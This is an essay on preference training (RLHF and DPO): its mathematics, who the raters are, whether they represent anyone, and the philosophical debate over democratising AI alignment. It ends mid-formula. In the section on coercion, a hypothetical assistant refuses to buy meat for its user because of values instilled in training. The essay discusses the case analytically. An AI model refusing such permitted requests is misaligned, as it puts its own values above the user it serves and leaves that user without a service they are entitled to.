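# Whose judgements count as "human feedback", and whether it changes what preference-trained models learn

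## How human judgements enter preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It is one kind of preference training, which includes every method that adjusts a model towards outputs that people judged better. These people are called raters, though many papers call them annotators or labellers. They are usually a small hired group, although the term "human feedback" could describe anyone's judgements. How much the choice of raters matters is an open question.

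Preference training comes late in a model's development. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which leaves it fluent but poor at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had completed only this first stage, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, funding for faith-based organisations and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through RLHF and other late training, answered in two sentences and gave the dates of Bush's time in office.

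RLHF is now one of several late stages of training. Developers also train models on sample answers, and on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. According to Lambert, preference training is largely for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Raters cannot look up the right answer to such questions, so their own judgement has the most influence there.

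### One comparison, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

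The comparison is then added to the training data as a triple of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The rater's reason is not recorded. A rater who knew that Zuma had left office and one who simply liked the longer, more careful reply would produce the same triple. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that developers often reduce ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", so a faint preference is recorded in the same way as a strong one. The choice is also a judgement rather than a fact about the answers. Raters work under instructions and time pressure and within a culture, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and they may reward a confident answer that is false.

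One triple teaches a model very little, so developers collect many. Most later work follows the template of InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and collected their rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking covered four to nine answers to one prompt, so one person's view of one prompt could supply between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

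The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would rate a new answer. They removed the last layer of a language model and trained it to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number.

At the next stage the raters are absent. The language model writes answers to prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, without any human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reward models are less accurate on text unlike the text they learned from, so the objective also penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point:

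$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started as. KL measures how much the two models' probabilities for answers differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to that difference.

Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons, but in each round the choices of a few dozen people affect how the model responds to prompts that none of them saw. If enough raters preferred responses that advised checking recent sources, the model may give that advice on unrelated subjects.

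### From choices to scores

To turn choices into numbers, most of this work relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or a 73% chance that A wins. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind the modern method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend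 only on the gaps. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point themselves, by giving the contractors' own written answers an average score of 0.

Training the reward model means choosing scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair the model incurs a penalty, the logistic loss, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

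| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted share preferring A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose that 100 raters compare the same two answers, and 73 choose A while 27 choose B. Each vote pushes on the gap between the two scores with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice (this is the slope of the loss). At a gap of 1, the model gives A a probability of 0.73, so each vote for A widens the gap with force 0.27 and each vote for B narrows it with force 0.73. Since 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, the forces cancel and the gap stops changing. Each vote for B has more effect than each vote for A, but only enough to make the model's probabilities match the raters' split.

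### The same pairs without a reward model

Developers can skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective above, reward minus drift, and use the fact that its best solution has a known form. The ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this means that an answer's score equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes that answer than the starting model did, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula:

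$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The language model's score for an answer depends on how far its probability of giving that answer has moved from that of the starting model, which developers keep unchanged for comparison. With the scaling factor $\beta$ at 0.5, a gap of 1 between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by about 7.4.

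DPO makes training much simpler for the engineer but changes nothing for the rater, because it uses the same triples and the same assumption about how people choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one and supplies no theory of whose preferences count.

### A formula with no term for the rater

The Bradley-Terry formula, as developers use it, contains a prompt, two answers and a score, but no variable for the person choosing. Liu and colleagues point out that the model therefore assumes all raters share one underlying preference mechanism, so the same probabilities hold whoever supplies the label. Each rater's choices are treated as noisy measurements on a single scale.

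That assumption made more sense in the method's original setting. Christiano and colleagues wrote their formula for one "human overseer", who watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better one. They also assumed a 10% chance that any response was random, to allow for slips. An odd answer probably is a slip when the task is to tell which clip looks more like a backflip, but it may well be an opinion when the task is to say which reply to a political or personal question is better.

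The formula cannot distinguish between two situations that could produce the 73–27 split. All 100 raters could lean mildly towards A, each liable to waver if asked again, or 73 could choose A every time and 27 choose B every time. Training returns a gap of 1 in both cases. A model that always gives answer A would suit everybody a little better in the first case, but in the second it would give 27 people an answer they consistently reject. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, describes such pooling as fitting an average rater who corresponds to no individual. More data of the same kind may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the hidden mix of rater types requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices.

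It is easier to measure how often raters disagree than to find out why. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but this figure does not show how much of their disagreement came from mistakes and how much from real differences of view.

Some versions of the formula include the rater. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person $i$ a separate score function, $r_i$, in place of the common $r$. Liu and colleagues make a smaller change, keeping the common scale but multiplying the gap between scores by a reliability number for each rater. This helps with carelessness but does little for honest disagreement, because a rater whose tastes are consistent but different can only be represented as unreliable on the common scale.

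A reasonable defence of the pooled formula is to treat it as a poll rather than a measure of one true score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the labels as samples from a population's preferences, so a gap of 1 correctly represents 73% favouring A. But the score then depends on which population the raters came from and on the method of counting, which theorists have related to a voting rule called the Borda count. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* denies that pooling many evaluators' comparisons recovers any neutral "human preference".

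### Where the choice of people enters

Training uses the raters' labels but no information about the raters themselves. If a second group of raters, or a language model, made the same choices on the same pairs, the resulting model would be the same. Who the raters are can therefore affect the model only through decisions that influence which labels are produced and how they are combined. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, groups these decisions into selection, instructions, validation and aggregation, which apply to DPO as well as to RLHF.

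Selecting raters involves deciding how many people to use, what qualifications they need, and whether to draw them at random or pick them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors with a screening test, looking for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. Screening people for their judgement in this way makes them less like a random sample.

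The same people can rate answers differently depending on their instructions. The InstructGPT team told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models. If a user asked for something dangerous, the same contractor could rank two answers one way under the first instructions and the opposite way under the second.

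Validation checks whether a label counts as good, and the standard may be the judgements of other raters or of the designers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the researchers' judgements, because raters in an earlier project had liked summaries that its researchers thought were fairly poor. They trained raters to agree with the researchers, gave them regular feedback and monitored agreement, until raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Such training can undo much of the effect of selecting a varied pool of raters, because raters who have learned to reproduce the researchers' judgements will show fewer of their own differences.

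When several raters judge the same pair, designers must decide how to combine their judgements. If two of three raters prefer A, designers may record the majority verdict, "A", or the share, two-thirds. With the share, the fitted score gap settles at about 0.69, which predicts a 67% chance that a rater prefers A. The majority verdict omits the third rater's dissent, so the gap on that pair keeps widening until some other limit in training stops it. Where only one person rates each pair, there are no votes to count, and the loss combines judgements across similar prompts.

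Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. This raises two questions. The first is what "human" means in "human feedback", and whether the judgements of forty contractors could ever justify the term. The second is whether developers would get a different model if they replaced those contractors with other people, or kept them but combined their judgements by another rule.

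## What "human feedback" can mean and what each meaning requires

Describing a set of judgements as "human feedback" can mean at least four things. Each meaning requires a developer to make different choices about whom to hire and what to do with their answers, and a dataset can fit one meaning but not another.

| What "human" claims | What makes it true | What makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| No machine produced the judgements | People compared the answers and chose between them | A language model chose, or raters copied a language model's choices |
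| The judgements are those of the people hired | The labels record what these people thought | Raters guessed what their employer wanted, or the employer changed their labels |
| The judgements stand for a named population | The developer names the population, then recruits raters and counts their judgements so that the results match it | Recruitment, screening or counting favours some of the population's views over others |
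| The judgements stand for humanity | The pool matches everyone alive, or nearly everyone would judge the same way | Many people outside the pool would judge differently |

Developers can no longer assume that a person made the judgement. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model ranks the answers instead of human raters. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of this, the model applies a list of written principles. Coyne discusses a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, in which the developer lets an outside body choose the principles. That body is picked because it is representative or has some other quality that makes it legitimate. No person compares answers in this variant, so the labels are not literally human feedback, though they may express a public's views better than the choices of forty contractors do.

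A person can also make a judgement that is not their own. A rater who finds a joke harmless may mark it as offensive because the company's instructions require it. The label then records what the company wants, even though a person produced it.

A claim that raters represent a population is incomplete until the developer says which population. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) adds that the developer must say in what respect the raters resemble it. Gender, ethnicity, age, social class and nationality are the obvious characteristics to compare, and cultural background may matter as much, although it is harder to measure. A pool of raters that matches a country by age and sex can still be far more or less religious than the country's population.

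According to Dahlgren Lindström, Coelho Mollo and Dobbe, AI companies and researchers often say that RLHF makes models conform to "human values". If this means that the raters are a fair sample of everyone alive, it is almost certainly false, and González Barman and colleagues think that such a panel "seems hardly possible". It could also mean that nearly anybody would share the raters' judgements. That is plausible for a task like picking the better backflip, where a few people's judgements can stand in for everyone's. On contested subjects, there may be few such shared judgements. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, raise the worry that whatever all affected people could agree on would be a lowest common denominator, too minimal to regulate an AI system.

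### Small pools and skewed pools

Being small and being unrepresentative are separate problems for a rater pool, and fixing one does not fix the other. Critics often raise them together, describing pools as "small and unrepresentative."

Take a population that divides evenly on whether a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion, and suppose that a developer draws $n$ raters from it at random. The share of raters in favour will vary from draw to draw, with a standard error (the typical distance from the true share, $p$) of

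$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.079$$

for a pool of 40, or about 8 percentage points. Roughly one pool in twenty will miss by more than 15 points, so an evenly divided public can easily look like one with a clear majority. Small groups fare worse. If a group makes up 2% of the population, each random draw misses it with probability 0.98, and all 40 draws miss it with probability $0.98^{40}$, or 45%. The pool contains exactly one member in another 36% of cases, and then one person's quirks stand in for the whole group. The developer would need about 150 random raters to bring the chance of missing the group down to 5%.

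Forty raters who compare answers to thousands of prompts provide a lot of information about their own tastes, but they are still a sample of only forty people. Collecting more labels from them does not help estimate what the wider population prefers.

Adding more people helps if they are recruited at random. Suppose instead that the developer recruits through one online work platform, and that people who want the chatbot to give its opinion are one and a half times as likely as others to work there. The platform's workers then split 60–40 in favour of the chatbot giving its opinion, while the population splits 50–50. The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square distance from the true 50%) for four possible pools.

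| Pool | Share in favour, on average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people at random from the population | 50% | 7.9 points |
| 4,000 people at random from the population | 50% | 0.8 points |
| 40 people from the platform | 60% | 12.6 points |
| 4,000 people from the platform | 60% | 10.0 points |

Increasing the pool from 40 to 4,000 platform workers removes nearly all the random sampling error but leaves the 10-point bias unchanged. Twenty-five people drawn at random from the population would give as accurate an estimate as the 4,000 workers. The larger pool may be more misleading than the pool of 40, because its result looks more precise.

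Selection bias can arise whenever people choose whether to take part. González Barman and colleagues make this point about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. By January 2024 users in 193 countries could press them, but those users were probably younger and better educated than the world's population, and some kinds of people are more inclined than others to give feedback. A developer can give extra weight to underrepresented groups, but this corrects the bias only if, for example, older people who use the platform think like older people who don't.

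The 8-point figure applies only to random draws, so it does not cover a screened pool like InstructGPT's. Calculating how much such a pool differs from a population requires separate information about both.

### What a rater is for

Whether either defect matters depends on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for them, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. The roles are easiest to tell apart when raters and designers disagree. Suppose raters mark a joke about priests as offensive and the designers think it harmless.

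If the raters' role is extension, their job is to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. A rater who departs from that judgement has made a mistake, and the designers have no reason to keep the label. If the role is evidence, a rater who disagrees may have noticed something the designers missed, so the designers would be irrational to ignore the disagreement, although they may still conclude that the rater is wrong. If raters have authority, their verdict gives the designers a reason to change the model because of who the raters are, whether or not it changes the designers' minds.

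Evidence takes two forms that call for different pools. Raters may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about what a community believes or prefers. Coyne derives a different set of design choices for each role:

| Role | Selection | Instructions | Validation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would; drop those who diverge | Ask what best fits company policy | Compare with the designers' own labels, or check that raters agree | A majority verdict is usually enough |
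| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Ask what is true, given what the rater knows | Check that raters agree | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who know the community well | Ask whether most people would find the answer offensive | Avoid both tests | Keep the shares |
| Authority | A random and representative pool | Ask whether the system should be able to give the answer | Avoid both tests | Open to moral argument, with majority rule as a starting point |

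Ordinary practice is most likely to go wrong in the validation column. Agreement among raters is a good sign when they are all trying to detect the same thing. But if 40% of a community finds the joke offensive, a unanimous pool misrepresents the community, and a developer who drops dissenters to raise agreement makes the record less accurate.

Coyne's roles also explain why people who ask for "diverse" raters may want something different from people who ask for "representative" ones. Someone who needs evidence about a community's views should want its groups in proportion. Someone looking for harms should want a wide range of people, because those in a particular position may foresee an injury that outsiders overlook. For this purpose, ten members of a 2% group in a pool of 100 could be more useful than two. Under extension there is no reason to want either kind of pool, because raters who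 resemble the designers would do the job best.

Published projects give raters different roles. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He reads Anthropic's early RLHF work as evidence because Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. "Jury learning" lets a designer choose whose labels decide a case, and he reads it as authority.

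### When a majority is good evidence

For questions of fact, the main argument for asking many people is Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from the eighteenth century. Suppose that $n$ raters, an odd number, each have the same probability $p$ of being right and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right. If $p$ is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as the pool grows, and if $p$ is below one half, it approaches 0.

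| Raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 41 | 90% | 26% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

So a panel of forty-one mediocre judges can be excellent, but if the judges are slightly worse, the panel can be much less reliable than any of them. This second case is realistic for language models. González Barman and colleagues note that raters may prefer a concise, simple answer to a scientifically adequate one, and a fluent falsehood can lower the average rater's chance of being right to below one half on the questions where the developer needs help.

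The theorem's other weak point is its assumption that raters judge independently. Steingrüber and Baum observe that real voters almost never satisfy the theorem's assumptions in their strict form, although theorists have weakened them. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads them. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 41 is now right on only about 80% of the questions. Adding more raters will not raise that figure, because they share the misconception. When feedback is used as evidence about facts, variety in the pool is therefore useful for keeping raters from all making the same mistake.

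The theorem also doesn't favour the public over specialists. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a defender of expert rule can apply it to a panel of experts. If five independent experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time, which is more often than the forty-one.

Their other objection is that the theorem presupposes a correct answer, which questions about values may not have. People who favour choosing AI's values democratically often start by doubting that moral questions have correct answers, or that anyone could know them. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the claim that a crowd is good at finding those answers. On whether a chatbot sounds too cheerful, for example, a majority of 41 can report a taste, but that taste can't be correct or incorrect.

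### Mixed roles and misattribution

Applying company policy, reporting the truth and representing the public are different roles, and Coyne thinks a single pool of raters cannot coherently combine some of them. Extension and authority conflict outright, because raters can have authority only if they judge independently of the designers. Selecting raters for agreement, coaching them with worked examples and overruling them when they deviate all suppress that independence.

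Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since a rater cannot aim at both the designers' opinion and the truth when the two differ. Coyne allows an exception for designers who themselves want the model to follow the truth or the community's standards. They should then choose raters who are good at detecting those. Evidence and authority combine more easily, and Coyne compares them to the reasons for accepting a jury's verdict, an example he takes from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to accept the verdict because juries tend to find the truth and because the court selected the jurors at random.

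Labels from an incoherent design can still train a model, but the designers can no longer say what the labels mean. Coyne's example is the InstructGPT instruction to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A contractor reading it could not tell whether to apply OpenAI's standard of harm, the public's or their own. If raters guess differently, the reward model learns a blend of answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this could partly explain why raters agree with one another so little, though he has no experiment to support it.

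The charge of incoherence is strongest when raters have two roles on the same question. A developer can reasonably test raters on the capital of France, drop those who fail, and leave the rest free to say what offends them. Coyne similarly recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and collecting judgements on each from suitable people in a suitable way. The developer must still decide how much each dimension should count when, for instance, the most accurate answer is also the most offensive. Coyne concedes this, but replies that a single pooled rating already weights the dimensions without anyone having chosen the weights.

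Coyne's most serious charge is misattribution, in which a developer misdescribes the raters' role. Suppose a company recruits a balanced sample of the public, trains them until they agree with the researchers, and then announces that the public shaped its model. The labels express the researchers' views, but the announcement shifts some of the responsibility for them to the raters. When the model causes harm, the company can say it merely deferred to the public. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham coined for using a technology to obscure who is responsible for a decision.

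Coyne argues that this is a danger but does not accuse any particular company of it. The charge fits the InstructGPT team poorly, since the team was open about whose preferences it used. An outsider could test the charge against any developer by checking records of how many labels the designers overruled, why they dismissed raters, and what population they claimed to consult.

### Where a rater's authority could come from

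Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has authority just by being a rater. He suggests that a group could acquire it under two conditions. The raters must be a random or representative selection of the population, forming a kind of "mini-legislature", and the developer must agree to be bound by them, if only implicitly in how it sets up their role.

Raters can gain authority in ways other than random selection. Coyne himself lists consent, fairness, usefulness for achieving some end, and democratic representation as grounds that philosophers have given for authority. For example, a patients' association could elect members to rate a medical chatbot, and the vote would give them their authority. Random selection suits RLHF mainly because nobody elects raters. It is also not enough by itself, since governments don't have to obey the random samples of people that pollsters survey.

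The developer's agreement gives the raters' judgements an authority that a poll lacks, but it binds only the developer. Users of the model have made no such agreement, so for them the raters' authority must rest on how the raters were chosen. The size of the pool matters here too, because members of a group that makes up 2% of the population have little reason to defer to a randomly drawn panel of forty that had a 45% chance of including none of them.

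Raters can have authority even though they are paid, as legislators and jurors do. The developer's control over them is a harder problem. Coyne answers that governments create agencies that operate at arm's length, and that a developer could treat its raters the same way. The comparison holds only to the extent that the developer gives up control. In ordinary RLHF, the developer writes the questions, picks the answers to compare, decides how to count the votes and may discard the results.

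*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) uses Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation" to separate consultation from power. People on the middle rungs give opinions that carry little weight, while those at the top help set the agenda and make the final decision. For AI, that decision would have to include the option of refusing a system altogether, which a rater who must choose between answer A and answer B does not have. Hired raters could in principle hold authority, but developers normally define the job in a way that gives them almost none.

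People may value control over a decision even when it doesn't change the outcome. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer. Letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups left it unchanged. Wielinga and Buijsman think this suggests that people value being heard, but they acknowledge that participants may simply have discovered that no better division existed. On their reading, the public could think one rater pool's model fairer than another's even if both pools produced identical labels, and therefore identical models.

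Coyne also considers two reasons for leaving the decision with the designers. Companies own their models, and how the models address users affects the companies' reputations. He thinks this favours extension for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Ownership is a much weaker reason in politics, where he recommends authority, for example on whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that the winner is a matter of fact, but thinks the public should decide whether the model stays silent. A drawback of authority here is that a representative panel might vote to withhold something true.

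The other reason is accountability. Under extension the developer clearly remains responsible for what the model does, whereas a developer that defers to raters has some excuse for not interfering. This is a sound argument against vague delegation, but it is less persuasive against delegation as such, because a company can remain accountable for choosing the panel, for the questions it asked and for releasing the model, much as a government answers for the agencies it creates.

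### The pluralist case and its critics

González Barman and colleagues argue that varied raters would make models more reliable as well as fairer. They draw on philosophers of science such as Helen Longino, who see knowledge as a social product that improves when people with different assumptions criticise one another. One of their examples is primatology, where explanations centred on male animals until more women entered the field and noticed that female animals actively shaped hierarchies. They expect the same of rater pools, because people in different social positions notice different errors and a homogeneous group cannot notice what all its members have failed to consider.

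One objection is that moral and political variety will make a model less objective. The reply, which follows the philosopher Heather Douglas, is that no inquiry is free of values, and that a result can still be objective if it takes a balanced position across a range of values or survives open discussion among varied participants. The same proposal would keep sexist and racist values from guiding the instructions. It would set the boundary using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many states already accept, at least formally.

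The analogy with science is incomplete. New perspectives correct old mistakes in science because scientists read and criticize one another's work. Raters usually work alone, and the training loss combines their choices without requiring them to answer criticism. A varied pool of raters may therefore produce an average of several partial views rather than a better view. González Barman and colleagues seem aware of this, because they also propose platforms on which raters discuss and revise their evaluations. That proposal fits their argument better than only changing who is recruited.

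Their direct evidence is thin. They cite a study in which members of educational and opinion minorities reported worse experiences with GPT-3 on subjects such as climate change, and they ask whether the raters were the cause. The text the model was first trained on could equally be responsible. They also grant that variety may reduce accuracy when raters lack expertise in the subject.

The argument from fairness does not depend on accuracy. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) separates the technical problem of building values into a system from the normative problem of deciding which values those should be. In later work, Gabriel and Keeling warned that aligning a system with one moral scheme could impose values on people who reject them. Steingrüber and Baum apply the distinction to RLHF, which they regard as addressing only the technical problem. The labels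 could come from a panel of moral philosophers or a random sample of citizens, so RLHF is not inherently more democratic than any other method. In practice, the two problems overlap when raters are told only to choose the "harmless" response, because each choice then settles part of the normative problem.

"Democratising AI" also has several meanings. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes wider access to AI's use, development, profits and governance. A larger rater pool slightly widens access to development, but it gives nobody a say in governance unless the results constrain the developer. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective democratisation requires democratic governance, and counts public exercises by Meta and Anthropic as first steps.

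In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation meets no real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the demand. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

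The argument about legitimacy is the most important of these for rater pools. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct it, participation is slow and expensive and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a shared system of cooperation could justify it, but Himmelreich denies that AI adds any of these to what society already contains. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, which is now part of medicine, finance and the courts, and that its effects are inseparable from those of the institutions that use it. They acknowledge that this stretches the word "coercion" from forcing someone to act to leaving them no way to avoid a system.

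Steingrüber and Baum offer a sharper test, based on whether an AI system coerces its users. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of the values in its training, a user who can easily switch to another assistant, or walk to a shop, is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. But if the assistant has become the standard way to shop, the refusal restricts what the user can do, and someone must justify it. Even then, they say, defenders of democratic control must show that the coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not solve the problem by other means, such as ensuring that people can always choose between differently aligned systems. The democratic procedure also needs rules, such as equal votes, which some of those affected might reject before any vote.

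In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer the sceptics more broadly. They consider eight common arguments against democratisation to be misconceptions, but accept that it may have real drawbacks.

The two camps disagree less about raters than their titles suggest. Himmelreich's objection about legitimacy applies to treating raters as authorities. It barely applies to a company that recruits varied people because they notice more, although his point about cost applies in both cases. The pluralists' claim about reliability would hold even if nobody had a right to be consulted. The camps do disagree about cases like the meat-refusing assistant, where the answer depends on the market as well as on philosophy. If competing developers use similar raters and similar instructions, a user who switches products may get the same refusal.

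## Who has supplied the judgements

The public record only partly shows whether competing developers use similar raters. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each described the people who had rated answers for an early assistant, and the two companies had taken quite different approaches. Much less is public about the raters of later models, and developers now also use kinds of feedback in which people play a smaller part.

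### OpenAI's contractors

Ouyang and colleagues found the InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a four-part screening test. They flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers checked how often these judgements matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement and an average mark of six, but made the final choice subjectively.

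The team used the question about cultural groups as a substitute for demographic hiring criteria, which it could not use for legal reasons. Other developers who want a representative pool may face the same obstacle. Asking people what they feel comfortable judging is a weak substitute, since a person can feel confident judging slurs against a group and still misjudge them.

About 40 people got the job, and 19 answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Fourteen respondents were under 35 and 17 had a university degree. The percentages for nationality imply that 18 people answered that question, including four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one citizen each of seven other countries. By that count, 13 were citizens of low- or middle-income countries. Nothing similar is known about the other contractors, who were more than half of the pool.

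Lodoen and Orchard (2025) generalise from these few replies to a whole workforce. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they describe OpenAI's annotators as "predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals" and say these two groups make up half of all its crowdworkers. The InstructGPT survey covered one project and included eight Filipino or Bangladeshi annotators.

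The preferences of people other than the contractors also shaped the data. Ouyang and colleagues included themselves among these people, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also included OpenAI's customers, who wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set and so determined most of what the contractors had to judge. OpenAI had admitted those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. The team wrote that it was not claiming any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

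Most of the prompts were uncontroversial. Of the prompts in the reward model's training set that contractors tagged, 6.9% had sensitive content, 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. A rater's politics or religion could therefore directly affect only a small part of the data, though their taste in tone and length could affect nearly all of it. To save money, the team assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each, so it could not see where raters would have disagreed about them.

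### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic recruited mainly on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited MTurk workers who lived in the United States and held the site's "Masters" qualification, and also hired freelancers on Upwork. They had tried MTurk workers from other countries and thought their data was considerably worse. That conclusion, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study, kept most of the world's MTurk workers out of the pool.

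The workers talked with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the better response, and the conversation continued from it. In the other task, red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

The team found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. It chose which workers to keep by reading how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. The resulting "select" group of around 30, about half from each site, regularly received high-priority tasks. A larger group of MTurk workers mostly did red-teaming and worked less regularly.

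When work is this uneven, a headcount overstates how many people's views the data contain. A standard correction is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

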